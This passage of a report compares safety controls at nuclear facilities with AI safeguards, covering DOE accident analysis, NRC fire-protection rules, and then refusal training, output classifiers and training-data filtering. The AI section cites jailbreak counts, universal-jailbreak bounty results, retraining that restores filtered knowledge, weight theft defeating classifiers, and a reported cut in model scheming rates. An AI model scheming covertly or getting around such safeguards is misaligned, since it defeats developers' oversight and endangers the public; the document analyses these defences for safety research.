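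Analysts also treat quantity limits differently from other procedures in the accident analysis. The contractor first estimates the dose from each accident without any controls, to find out which controls the facility needs. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014*, updated in June 2026, the analyst generally may not assume at this stage that people follow procedures. But the analyst may assume limits on the quantity or concentration of radioactive material if a specific administrative control enforces them.

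The exception can decide whether a facility needs safety-class controls. DOE's threshold for them is a dose of 25 rem to a member of the public. If a fire would give a dose of 40 rem with an unrestricted inventory, and the dose is proportional to the inventory, limiting the inventory to half would reduce the dose to 20 rem. The contractor might then not need a safety-class sprinkler system, although DOE still expects it to consider safety-class controls for any dose between 5 and 25 rem. The lower dose depends on staff counting the inventory correctly, so DOE wants the limit enforced very reliably.

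A limit on combustible material does not qualify for the exception, even though it too needs no action during a fire. If the analyst assumed from the start that the building contained little to burn, the calculated fire would be small, and the analysis might never show a need for sprinklers. A procedure would then replace an available engineered control without anyone having compared the two. The contractor may still propose the combustible limit later, when it chooses among controls.

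### What DOE's 2026 answers change

In spring 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) responded to a complaint that DOE-STD-3009 gave inconsistent guidance on procedures. It said that a contractor can select an administrative control and still follow the order of preference, because choosing controls is a matter of judgement. The contractor may even choose a procedure over available equipment if it provides a sufficient technical basis. This is more permissive than DOE-STD-1186, which recommends using procedures only when adequate engineered controls are not readily available.

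The answer describes three situations. Procedures that remove or reduce hazardous material come before the six steps, because minimising the material is the first priority. Choosing a preventive procedure over mitigative equipment may also be justified if the procedure effectively eliminates a release. An existing facility may need to rely on a procedure if installing preventive equipment would require an infeasible redesign.

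The second situation reverses part of the six-step order, which ranks mitigative equipment above preventive procedures. The case for this reversal is good when the procedure keeps a material off the site entirely, since filters are unnecessary if there is nothing to release. It is weaker for some of the other measures that DOE lists as ways of limiting hazardous material. For example, a height limit for stacks of drums leaves all the material in the building, and a worker can break the rule with a single forklift lift.

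For existing facilities, DOE can go further and accept the risk of some accidents that have no viable control. An answer from January 2024 covers accidents that could give a high dose to workers elsewhere on the site, including cases where a control would cost too much for the risk it reduces. The contractor must explain the lack of a viable control in its safety analysis, and DOE decides whether to accept the remaining risk and records why. This resembles the infeasibility exception in workplace law.

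DOE added two more answers in June 2026, and neither changes the order of preference. In one, DOE warns contractors not to exclude material from the accident analysis merely because they could exclude it when classifying the facility's overall hazard. For instance, material in a strong shipping container still counts unless the contractor can show the container would survive the accident being analyzed.

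### Scoring controls at nuclear fuel plants

DOE leaves the choice largely to judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial plants that process uranium into reactor fuel, and its regulations require accidents with high consequences to be "highly unlikely" and those with intermediate consequences to be "unlikely". Appendix A to chapter 3 of its 2015 *Standard Review Plan for Fuel Cycle Facilities License Applications* (NUREG-1520) gives an example of an acceptable numerical scoring method for making the choice, though plants may use other methods.

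Each score is an exponent of ten. A score of −1 means about once in ten years or one failure in ten demands, and −2 means about once in 100 years or one failure in 100 demands. Adding the scores is therefore the same as multiplying the frequencies and probabilities. An accident sequence counts as highly unlikely if its total is −5 or lower, which means it occurs at most about once in 100,000 years.

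The method has separate scores for controls that must work all the time, such as a leakproof pipe, and controls that must respond to an event, such as an automatic valve. An enhanced administrative control is a procedure supported by a device, such as an alarm that prompts the operator.

| Type of control | Frequency of failure, if it must work continuously | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
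| Single passive engineered | −2 | −3 or −4 |
| Single active engineered | −1 | −2 or −3 |
| Enhanced administrative | −1 | −2 or −3 |
| Simple administrative, in routine planned work | 0 | −2 or −3 |
| Simple administrative, in response to a rare unplanned event | Not applicable | −1 or −2 |

The scores in the last column are more favorable to procedures than the hierarchy of controls might suggest. In routine work, a simple procedure can get the same score as a single active device. It loses about a factor of ten when people must respond to a rare event, which fits the human error data discussed earlier. For both procedures and equipment, any score below −1 also requires good management, including audits and control of changes to the plant.

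The appendix applies the method to a machine that blends uranium oxide powder. If enough powder collects in one place and water gets into it, a nuclear chain reaction can start and give nearby workers a dangerous dose of radiation. Water makes this possible by slowing neutrons, which then split uranium more readily. The accident therefore requires two failures at the same time, one that puts powder on the floor and one that lets water into the room.

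The blender's design, including a double gasket at its outlet, keeps the powder in, and its failure scores −1. A set of measures, mostly passive equipment such as double-walled pipes, floor drains and a sound roof, keeps water out, and its failure scores −2. The method also scores how long the first failure lasts, because the second failure must happen before someone corrects the first. Powder stays on the floor for about an hour, roughly a ten-thousandth of a year, which scores −4. Water stays for eight hours, which scores −3.

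If the powder leaks first, the total is −1 − 4 − 2 = −7. If the water arrives first, it is −2 − 3 − 1 = −6. The accident is highly unlikely either way.

Now suppose the plant relied on a procedure to keep water out. The scores for procedures in the table give the following totals.

| What keeps water out | Powder leaks first | Water arrives first | Highly unlikely in both cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
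| Mostly passive equipment | −1 − 4 − 2 = −7 | −2 − 3 − 1 = −6 | Yes |
| Enhanced procedure | −1 − 4 − 1 = −6 | −1 − 3 − 1 = −5 | Yes, with no margin |
| Simple procedure | −1 − 4 + 0 = −5 | 0 − 3 − 1 = −4 | No |

The simple procedure is not acceptable, because under the second order of events the accident would happen about once in 10,000 years, ten times too often. An analyst who considered only the first order would have accepted it. The accident may be even more frequent than estimated, since a rule against bringing water into the room would not keep out water from a burst pipe.

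The plant could try to recover the missing factor of ten by inspecting the floor every hour. Water would then remain for an hour at most, which changes −3 to −4 and brings the total back to −5. But the inspection is another procedure, and the NRC expects formal monitoring before a plant claims that failures last much less than a month.

The protection a procedure provides also depends on how often people carry it out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an operator who samples a solution before transferring it to a tank whose shape could allow a chain reaction. If the sampling fails once in 100 transfers, a plant that makes ten transfers a year can expect one failure every ten years, which scores −1. A plant that makes 100 transfers a year can expect one every year, which scores 0. A plant can therefore lose most of the protection it claimed from a procedure just by increasing production.

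The NRC treats the scores as a screening tool, accurate to about a factor of ten, and wants plants to use their own operating records where they have them. Under its qualitative criteria, two simple procedures would not normally be enough to make an accident highly unlikely unless the plant had strengthened them, particularly by making them more independent of each other. The type of control does not determine the score by itself. A passive control may be very reliable while it is in place, but a plant that manages equipment changes poorly can easily defeat it, for example by replacing a double-walled pipe with an ordinary one during a repair.

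## Reactor fire protection: operator actions and fire watches in place of barriers

The NRC's scoring method for fuel plants gives both procedures and equipment a score. Its fire rule for power reactors is more rigid. It lists three acceptable arrangements of barriers, distance and sprinklers, and none is a procedure. Many reactor owners nevertheless came to rely on staff to go to valves and circuit breakers during a fire and operate them by hand. The NRC then had to decide whether to forbid this, approve it case by case or write it into the rule.

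### Three ways to protect one train

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps and valves must keep cooling it. Plants have duplicate sets of this equipment, called trains. One train is enough to reach and maintain hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot. If the cables of both trains run through the same room, a fire there can disable both trains, which is called a common-cause failure.

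A fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a group critical of the industry, describes it in its *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service on Fire Protection Program* (2005). Workers were checking for air leaks with a candle, which ignited sealing material and cable insulation. The fire burned for seven hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them safety-related. Staff kept the reactors cool by switching to alternative equipment, operating some of it by hand and rigging temporary wiring.

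Manual actions had saved the plant. To keep one fire from disabling both trains, however, the NRC's investigators recommended a combination of electrical isolation, distance, barriers and sprinklers rather than greater reliance on manual actions. In 1980 the NRC turned this advice into a rule, Appendix R to its reactor regulations. Where both trains have cables or equipment in the same fire area outside the reactor's containment, paragraph III.G.2 requires the owner to keep one train free of fire damage in one of three ways.

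| Option | Barrier or distance | Fire detectors and automatic suppression |
|---|---|---|
| a | A barrier between the trains that can withstand fire for 3 hours | Not required |
| b | More than 20 feet between the trains, with nothing combustible in the gap | Required |
| c | A barrier around one train that can withstand fire for 1 hour | Required |

Appendix R applies only to reactors licensed before 1979, but most newer ones have similar commitments in their licences. The NRC judged in *Fire Protection Program* (2005) that the 3-hour barrier generally protects best, because it gives firefighters ample time to control a fire by hand. The other two options give them less time, so sprinklers or another automatic system must attack the fire promptly.

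Elsewhere in the plant, the rule allows manual actions if the burning area contains only one of the trains, or if the plant has an alternative shutdown system for that area. Opening a particular valve by hand may therefore comply with the rule after a fire in one room but break it after a fire in the next. The distinction makes sense because a fire in the first room leaves the other train undamaged, whereas a fire in the second may damage both.

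### How procedures replaced barriers

The NRC knew in 1980 that some existing plants would struggle to comply, so it let owners apply for exemptions. It refused some requests but approved a large number for 60 licensees, and NIRS puts the total approved at more than 850. Some exemptions allowed specific manual actions where the plant's layout made separation difficult.

A second wave of manual actions had no such approval. Many plants had enclosed their cables in Thermo-Lag, a fire-resistant material sold for 1-hour and 3-hour barriers. In the early 1990s it emerged that its testing was flawed and that the barriers would not last as long as the rule required. NIRS says that the NRC declared them inoperable in 1992, and that by 1998 it had issued 17 orders covering 24 reactors whose owners had not resolved the problem.

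Several years later, inspectors found that many owners had neither replaced the Thermo-Lag nor separated the cables. Some relied on manual actions instead. According to NIRS, the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina had more than 100 unapproved manual actions. But in June 2002 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, told the NRC that such actions had been common even before the problems with Thermo-Lag came to light.

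The industry believed that past practice and NRC guidance permitted these actions. It called the NRC's objection a backfit, meaning a new requirement imposed on an existing plant, which the agency must normally justify. The NRC answered in its *Response to Public Comments on the Proposed Operator Manual Actions Rule* that paragraph III.G.2 lists the acceptable methods and that manual actions are not among them. Without an approved exemption, manual actions did not comply with the rule, even if the NRC had not objected in the past. An owner could not cite a favourable inspection report as approval, because inspectors have no authority to waive the rule.

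The NRC's reading follows from the rule's purpose as well as its list. Paragraph III.G.2 requires one train to stay free of fire damage, while plants that rely on a manual action usually assume that the fire has damaged something and that a person can work around it.

The NRC was more worried about compliance than about safety. Its *Regulatory Analysis of Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions Proposed Rule* (2004) said that inspections had produced too little evidence to show that the general use of manual actions was unsafe. NRC staff did worry that some actions might not be feasible, since nobody had set common criteria for them. According to NIRS, however, inspectors repeatedly found that owners could not show that the actions would work in a serious fire. Neither account gives a failure rate, and serious fires are too rare to estimate one from experience.

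### The fourth option proposed in 2005

By then, the NRC risked receiving many exemption requests if it enforced the rule strictly. NIRS quotes an NRC employee who complained that the industry was holding the threat of 1,000 requests over the agency. In March 2005 the NRC proposed adding manual actions to paragraph III.G.2 as a fourth option. Owners who met set criteria would not need an exemption, and inspectors would check their analyses afterwards. The staff estimated the net benefit at $14 million to $17 million, depending on how far they assumed plants were already complying.

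The proposal attached several conditions:

- The area where the fire might occur must have detectors and an automatic suppression system.
- The owner must analyse each action on a timeline that runs from detection of the fire to hot shutdown and includes a margin for delays.
- The equipment, instruments and communications that the operator needs must still work despite the fire.
- The plant must have written procedures, trained operators and enough staff on site at all times.
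- A crew must demonstrate the action before the owner relies on it, and periodically afterwards.

NIRS objected that the NRC had offered no analysis showing that these actions protect as well as barriers. The NRC replied that it had called the protection "comparable, not equivalent" to options b and c. It accepted that replacing a passive barrier with human performance can increase risk, but thought the increase would be minimal if the actions were feasible.

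The difference in reliability between a barrier and an operator still matters where sprinklers are required. Suppose that sprinklers fail to control one fire in 20, and that in those fires a 1-hour barrier fails to save the cables one time in 100 and an operator fails one time in ten. The plant would lose its means of shutdown in one fire in 2,000 with the barrier and one in 200 with the operator. The sprinklers keep both rates low, but the rate with the operator is ten times as high. These probabilities are only illustrative, but the NRC supplied no figures of its own for the comparison.

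Industry objected to the sprinklers for different reasons. Owners said that their fire hazard analyses already showed where sprinklers were needed, that more water would increase the risk of flooding, and that installation would cost $10 million to $100 million per site. The NRC answered that it had based the requirement on safety, not cost. An owner could justify covering only part of an area, choose another type of suppression system, or build a 3-hour barrier, which needs no sprinklers.

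Companies also objected to the time margin in the NRC's draft guidance, which suggested that owners double the demonstrated time. They said that their analyses already assumed very severe fires, so doubling would count the same caution twice. The NRC conceded that doubling was only one acceptable method, and that an owner could instead show that its existing assumptions covered the uncertainty. But it still held that a margin was needed, because a rehearsal cannot reproduce smoke and other effects of a real fire.

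NIRS also argued that the rule would reward owners for years of violations and deprive the public of the chance to review exemption requests. The NRC did not dispute that owners who met the criteria would no longer file these requests, but it pointed out that owners who use any of the three existing options do not need an exemption either. That answer is formally correct, but an inspector can check a wall against its fire rating far more easily than a timeline full of assumptions about how people will act. NIRS said it would accept manual actions in addition to the existing layers of protection, but not as a substitute for any of them.

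The industry's objections to the sprinklers defeated the proposal. The proposal's main advantage was that it would avoid exemption requests, but owners said they would need exemptions from the sprinkler requirement instead. One company estimated 20 for each reactor. The NRC could have dropped the sprinklers, but it regarded them as essential when an operator's actions replace a barrier. It discussed its plan to close the matter at a public meeting in September 2005 and then withdrew the rule. NIRS and the Union of Concerned Scientists supported the withdrawal, while NEI said it was disappointed.

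### Feasible actions and reliable ones

The NRC kept the criteria and published them in October 2007 as *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), a guide for staff who review exemption requests. The guide sets two tests. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, with a high success rate, under the varying conditions of real fires. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

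An operator action that works in rehearsal may fail in a fire. The operator may encounter a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a corridor full of hoses. Breathing apparatus makes it harder to see and talk. A short circuit can drive a motorised valve so hard against its seat that nobody can open it by hand. The operator may also be at the far end of the plant, busy with another job. Under the guide, an action should generally get no credit if smoke could significantly affect visibility.

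For that reason the rehearsal should be as realistic as safety permits. The owner should pick a crew at random, not the one that trained most recently, and leave tools where they would normally be. Fire brigade members do not count towards the staff available for the action, since they would be fighting the fire.

NUREG-1852 uses an example to show how the two tests differ. A fire threatens cables that could open a reactor's relief valves by mistake, which would let cooling water escape. To prevent this, an operator must go to an electrical cabinet and pull the fuses. The plant has 20 minutes before harm occurs.

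| Step | Minutes in the rehearsal | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire and find the procedure | 5 | 5 |
| Choose an operator and give instructions | 1 | 6 |
| Walk to the cabinet | 1 | 7 |
| Find and pull the fuses | 1 | 8 |
| Report to the control room | 1 | 9 |

The rehearsal took nine minutes, less than the 20 available, so the action is feasible. If the analyst doubles the nine minutes to allow for delays, the total is 18, so the action also passes the reliability test. If the rehearsal had taken 11 minutes, the action would still have been feasible, but the doubled time of 22 minutes would have failed the reliability test. The owner would then have had to speed up the response, show that more than 20 minutes was available, or protect the cables.

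The factor of two came from six specialists whom the NRC brought together in April and May 2004, after a search had found almost no usable data. For the fuse example, their first estimates of the time needed in a real fire ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 times the rehearsed time. After they compared their reasons, the range narrowed to 2 to 3, with most estimates close to 2. For a more complicated case that took 24 minutes in rehearsal, they estimated 28 to 46 minutes.

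The specialists were less comfortable with a version of the first case in which the relief valves had already opened and the crew had to work out what was wrong. The rehearsed time was 4.5 minutes, and five of the six specialists suggested a total of at least 2.7 times that. They were short of time, did not revise these figures, and disagreed about which steps to include, so the result is weak. It still suggests that a factor of two may be too small when the crew must first diagnose a fault, which agrees with the human error data discussed earlier. The panel nevertheless recommended a single factor of at least two for all manual actions, provided the rehearsals were realistic and the owner met the other criteria.

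A time margin does not give a probability of failure. The specialists wanted roughly 95 per cent confidence that an action would fail no more than once in 100 times, but they thought a formal numerical target impractical. The guide may accept a single rehearsal by one crew, which is far too little evidence to prove such a figure. The margin protects against slowness, but much less against an operator going to the wrong cabinet without realising it.

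NUREG-1852 allows a smaller margin than doubling if the owner's other assumptions are cautious enough, for example if the owner calculated the 20 minutes by assuming that the fire destroys everything in the room at once. This addresses the industry's complaint about counting caution twice, but it leaves more to the NRC reviewer's judgement.

### Exemptions and the risk-informed alternative

Before granting an exemption to an owner who passes both tests, the NRC also considers whether the area keeps other layers of protection, such as detectors and automatic suppression. An owner who wants to do without them must justify that separately. Like an OSHA variance, an exemption covers a particular workplace and the measures described in the application. The NRC has said that exemptions are not the preferred way to comply.

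The criteria favour simple actions with plenty of time. If the operator has several hours to turn one valve in a part of the plant that the fire cannot reach, a short analysis may be enough. If several people must act in sequence within tens of minutes, NUREG-1852 states that its method may not be able to show that the action is reliable. The guide suggests that owners with complex cases may prefer to change the plant's design.

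The NRC defended its caution in replies to comments on the guide, saying that manual actions are typically less reliable than passive features and are not a defined layer of protection in their own right. Owners of boiling-water reactors had argued that the criteria were too strict for the small risk involved. The NRC answered that Appendix R provides no way to rank actions by their importance to risk, so the criteria have to suit every action an owner might propose.

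Section 50.48(c) of the NRC's regulations lets plant owners replace the prescriptive approach with NFPA 805, a National Fire Protection Association standard that uses risk estimates and performance goals, so that the importance of each action counts. Suppose a plant relies on a manual action in two rooms, and the operator would fail one time in ten in either. In the first room, a fire that threatens both trains occurs once in 1,000 years. In the second, which contains little that can burn, it occurs once in 100,000 years. The plant would lose both trains once in 10,000 years because of the first room, but only once in a million years because of the second. Paragraph III.G.2 treats the two rooms alike, whereas a risk analyst would spend the money for a barrier on the first room.

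The ranking of the rooms is more reliable than the totals. If the operator actually fails three times in ten, both totals triple, but the first room remains 100 times as important as the second. One commenter wanted the 2005 rule to include this kind of reasoning. The NRC declined to make one paragraph of a prescriptive rule risk-informed because owners could already adopt the risk-informed alternative for the whole plant.

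### Fire watches

An exemption can be permanent, but when a barrier or sprinkler system breaks down, the plant needs a compensatory measure only until someone repairs it. The usual measure is a fire watch, a person who patrols or stays in the affected area to look for signs of fire. The NRC's *Compensatory Measures to Satisfy the Fire Protection Program Requirements* (2005) says that plants typically need an hourly patrol for a degraded barrier, and a continuous watch with backup firefighting equipment for a suppression system that does not work.

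An hourly patrol replaces only a small part of what a barrier does. If a fire starts at a random moment, it will have burned for half an hour on average when the patrol arrives. NIRS says the Browns Ferry fire showed that operators can lose control of major safety equipment within 15 minutes. If cables fail that quickly and no detector raises the alarm, the patrol will arrive in time for only one fire in four. Even then, the watcher must still get someone to put the fire out. A patrol is more useful for noticing rubbish or hot work before a fire starts.

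The NRC warned that fire watches may not be the most effective measure. It listed alternatives including temporary barriers, temporary detectors or sprinklers, extra briefings and operator manual actions. A temporary barrier is often the closest replacement for a damaged one because it also works without human action.

Most owners have standard licence terms that let them switch to an alternative without asking the NRC first, as long as the change to the fire protection programme would not adversely affect the plant's ability to reach and maintain safe shutdown. The owner must compare the new measure with the one it replaces, considering what could burn or start a fire in the area, how the plant would detect and fight the fire and, where relevant, how likely people are to make a mistake. The owner must keep this evaluation for inspectors. Some owners without the standard terms need approval,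 as does any owner who wants to change a measure in the plant's technical specifications.

When manual actions serve as a compensatory measure, NRC inspectors check that they are feasible, using criteria issued in 2003, but the owner does not have to prove that they are reliable in the sense of NUREG-1852. This lower standard is defensible if the arrangement is brief. The NRC expects owners to complete the repair at the first available opportunity, and inspectors consider reliance on a compensatory measure when judging whether a repair is late. The 2005 guidance sets no maximum period.

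Thermo-Lag shows how long an interim period can last. If NIRS's date of 1992 is right, the NRC issued orders to the slowest owners six years after it found the barriers inoperable. Those owners reported between 1998 and 2001 that they had finished the required work, so some corrections took up to nine years. NIRS maintains that later inspections found a significant number of them had never done the work. The NRC replied that the orders remained in force and that it would deal with any violations, but it did not say whether the owners' reports had been accurate.

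A March 1998 memorandum on fire damage to electrical circuits let the NRC refrain from penalising certain violations. The agency later applied this enforcement policy to unapproved manual actions that were feasible and served as a compensatory measure. The policy was still in force more than seven years later, when the NRC decided to abandon the proposed rule. NIRS complained that such open-ended discretion damaged the agency's credibility, and the NRC promised to announce an end date. In January 2007 NEI asked the NRC to reinstate a similar policy while the two sides settled the remaining technical questions.

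These periods describe the whole industry, not the length of any one fire watch, and replacing barriers across a plant takes a long time. But owners also had little reason to hurry while a cheap procedure let them avoid penalties. By contrast, OSHA's initial order granting a temporary variance can last no more than a year.

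## AI safeguards sorted by how they work

The NRC's fire rule works because an inspector can tell a wall from an instruction. AI safeguards are harder to tell apart, since most of them are software or text. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use safeguards ranging from isolated computer networks to terms of service. Most of these can still be sorted with the test from the solvent workshop, which is to ask what happens at the moment of danger if nobody acts.

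A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's restrictions, while a customer could misuse it through an ordinary paid account. A safeguard may block one of these threats without blocking the other.

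### What must happen for each safeguard to work

| Safeguard | What must happen for it to work | Nearest level of the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Not building a dangerous capability, or filtering the training data | The developer removes the relevant material before training, and nobody puts it back | Elimination |
| Releasing a weaker model | The developer measures the model's abilities correctly and withholds the stronger one | Substitution |
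| Weight security and network isolation | The barriers have no gaps and stay correctly configured | Engineering, passive or active |
| Classifiers that block outputs | The classifier recognises a dangerous exchange and stops it | Active engineering, but contested |
| Refusal training | The model recognises a dangerous request and declines | Contested |
| Vetted access and account bans | Someone judges correctly whom to trust, and software enforces the decision | Administrative, with engineered enforcement |
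| Usage policies | Customers obey them | Administrative |
| Staff procedures | Employees follow them | Administrative |
| Written instructions to a model | The model follows them | Contested, but closest to administrative |

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for help with a weapon when no employee is on duty. If the developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data, the model can offer little help. A classifier can stop the answer automatically. An account ban can't help until a person or software has reviewed the conversation. The usage policy forbids the request but doesn't stop it, and weight security is irrelevant because the customer can use the model without stealing its weights.

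A usage policy against making weapons depends on the cooperation of the people who want to make them. Most workplace rules do not have this weakness. Workers who wear respirators, for example, protect themselves, so they have a reason to comply. The policy may still restrain careless customers, and it gives the developer grounds for closing an account.

Even well-meaning users ignore instructions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, when a Tesla on "Autopilot" failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. US investigators found that the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, contrary to Tesla's warnings.

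Staff procedures at an AI company are much like those at a chemical plant. If two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights, the second may miss the first one's mistake. The rule becomes an interlock if the storage system releases the weights only after both employees have entered separate keys.

A developer can also give a model written instructions, for instance not to contact outside computers during a test. Removing the network connection achieves the same aim without relying on the model to comply.

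Some arrangements combine several levels. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a training technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of a model, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could then offer the reduced model to everyone and the full model only to trusted users. This would be substitution for the public, while the protection for trusted users would depend on how well the developer vetted them.

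### Refusal training and classifiers

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, often by rewarding responses that people prefer. Specialists disagree about where this training belongs in the hierarchy of controls. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that a frontier model is safe, uses it as an example of hazard elimination, although the paper concedes that harmful output remains possible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, separates refusal training from methods that limit what a model can do. In its scheme, refusal training only keeps people from drawing out abilities the model has.

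The Forum's classification is more convincing, because a model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes later training as a "wrapper" over abilities that stay largely intact. People also get past refusals often. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. That number leaves out unsuccessful attempts, so it isn't a failure rate, but it is enough to show that refusals don't count as elimination.

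Refusal training acts on every request without an employee having to step in, so it isn't simply an administrative control either. But like a worker's training, it teaches a response that can fail in unfamiliar conditions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, for example, models tend to be less safe in languages for which they had little training data.

Refusal training probably belongs among active controls, with a failure rate that someone has to measure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites a result of this kind from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models. They reported that a form of training cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A tenfold improvement is respectable for an active control, but some scheming remained, so the training did not eliminate the hazard.

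A classifier is a program that estimates whether a request or an answer is dangerous. If it blocks the exchange automatically, it is an active engineering control. If it only alerts an employee, it depends on a person responding, as the siren in the workshop does. Classifiers can earn credit as safeguards even though they miss some dangerous exchanges, just as a chemical plant's automatic shut-off earns credit without being perfect. But the plant has a basis for the failure rate it claims, and an AI developer needs one too.

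Classifiers also work only while the developer hosts the model. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier. Theft of the weights would be a common-cause failure, because it would defeat classifiers, account bans and usage policies together.

A second common cause arises if the developer builds the classifier and the model it guards from the same base model. The classifier may then miss the same dangerous requests as the model. Suppose refusal training and the classifier each miss 5 per cent of dangerous requests. If the failures were independent, 0.25 per cent would get past both. With a common-cause share of 10 per cent, the formula used earlier for the thermometer checks gives 0.7 per cent, almost three times as many. A classifier built from a different base model might share fewer weaknesses with the model it guards, but two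 models trained on similar text could still have some in common.

### Two attempts to organise the safeguards

Ziosi and colleagues start from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards. The guide ranks inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. They arrange AI safeguards in a similar order, from training data outwards to the model, the system around it and the wider ecosystem, which includes documentation and incident reporting. They leave security out of scope, so their order omits the security of model weights, the closest thing in AI to a containment wall.

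The hierarchy's order may not hold for AI. The guide assumes that measures built into a product will probably stay effective. Filtering the training data may keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but it seems much less effective against simple tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training, also changes the model itself, yet attackers can often recover the knowledge.

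Industry practice partly reverses the hierarchy. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that developers relied more on safeguards applied after deployment than on limiting a model's capabilities, because they could implement and assess the later safeguards more reliably. It also noted that removing all risky biology and cybersecurity material from the training data would make a model much less useful to vaccine researchers and network defenders. The model might still piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. Elimination usually ranks first in a workplace because its effect is certain, but removing training data offers little of that certainty.

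*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the most extensive inventory, does not rank safeguards. In this MIT-led project, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They sorted the measures into 23 groups under four headings, but 16 did not fit any group.

| Heading | Examples | Measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | Testing, access management, monitoring | 295 | 36% |
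| Governance and oversight | Risk management, board committees | 248 | 30% |
| Transparency and accountability | Documentation, incident reporting | 171 | 21% |
| Technical and security | Weight security, model alignment, content filters | 101 | 12% |

The figures count recommendations, not what developers do or how much risk each measure removes, so the last row does not show that AI safety consists mostly of paperwork. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 measures, so the way they were drafted strongly affects the totals.

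The headings don't match the hierarchy of controls either. Removing harmful content from data, which may eliminate a hazard, is listed under operational process with incident response. The technical heading includes weight security and labels on AI-generated content. A regulator could use the taxonomy to check whether a developer had overlooked something, but not to decide whether one measure could replace another. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) objects that the taxonomy rests entirely on published documents, and extends it with measures that organisations used in real AI incidents.

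### How well filtering and classifiers have worked

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge related to biological threats out of language models. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards. Their filter searched each document for listed terms, kept those with fewer than two, and passed the rest to a classifier, which decided whether to keep them. A stricter version discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

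The filtered models knew much less about the target subject, based on exam questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied with a question. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, helped with this, but no combination withstood every attack.

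The results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and had little effect on other proteins. But further training on the removed data restored the lost performance with modest computing resources. They concluded that filtering was moderately effective but not durable.

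Filtering is therefore more like a rated fire barrier than like elimination when someone has both the weights and the missing data. It withstands a certain amount of retraining, and that amount varies by model. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot retrain it freely, so resistance to retraining matters most if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, because the developer cannot recall published copies.

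The best-documented classifiers belong to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer many different dangerous questions. The figures for the first version come from Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and those for its successor come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

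| | First version | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Unwanted refusals | 0.38% increase on harmless requests | 0.05% of all live requests refused |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a public bounty programme | None, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts |

The refusal rate for the newer system comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. Anthropic ran the classifiers as a shadow deployment, alongside the live service. The rate was low, at one refusal in 2,000 requests, which weakens the argument that such a control is too costly or too disruptive to be feasible. The rate does not measure how many dangerous requests the system would miss.

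The attack tests only partly address that question. To count as a universal jailbreak, an attack had to get answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. An attacker who needed only one answer could succeed without meeting that standard, and Cunningham and colleagues report a low but nonzero rate of high-risk vulnerabilities. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random and at a constant rate, finding none in 1,700 hours would show with 95 per cent confidence that the average time to find one is more than about 570 hours. However, attackers learn from their failures, so successive hours of attempts are not equivalent trials, as repeated tests of a valve would be.

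The system's two stages should not count as two layers of protection. The first stage screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a stronger classifier, so a dangerous exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If each stage missed one dangerous exchange in 100, the system would miss almost two in 100, not one in 10,000. The design's advantage is that it costs less and raises fewer false alarms.

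### Where the comparison with workplaces strains

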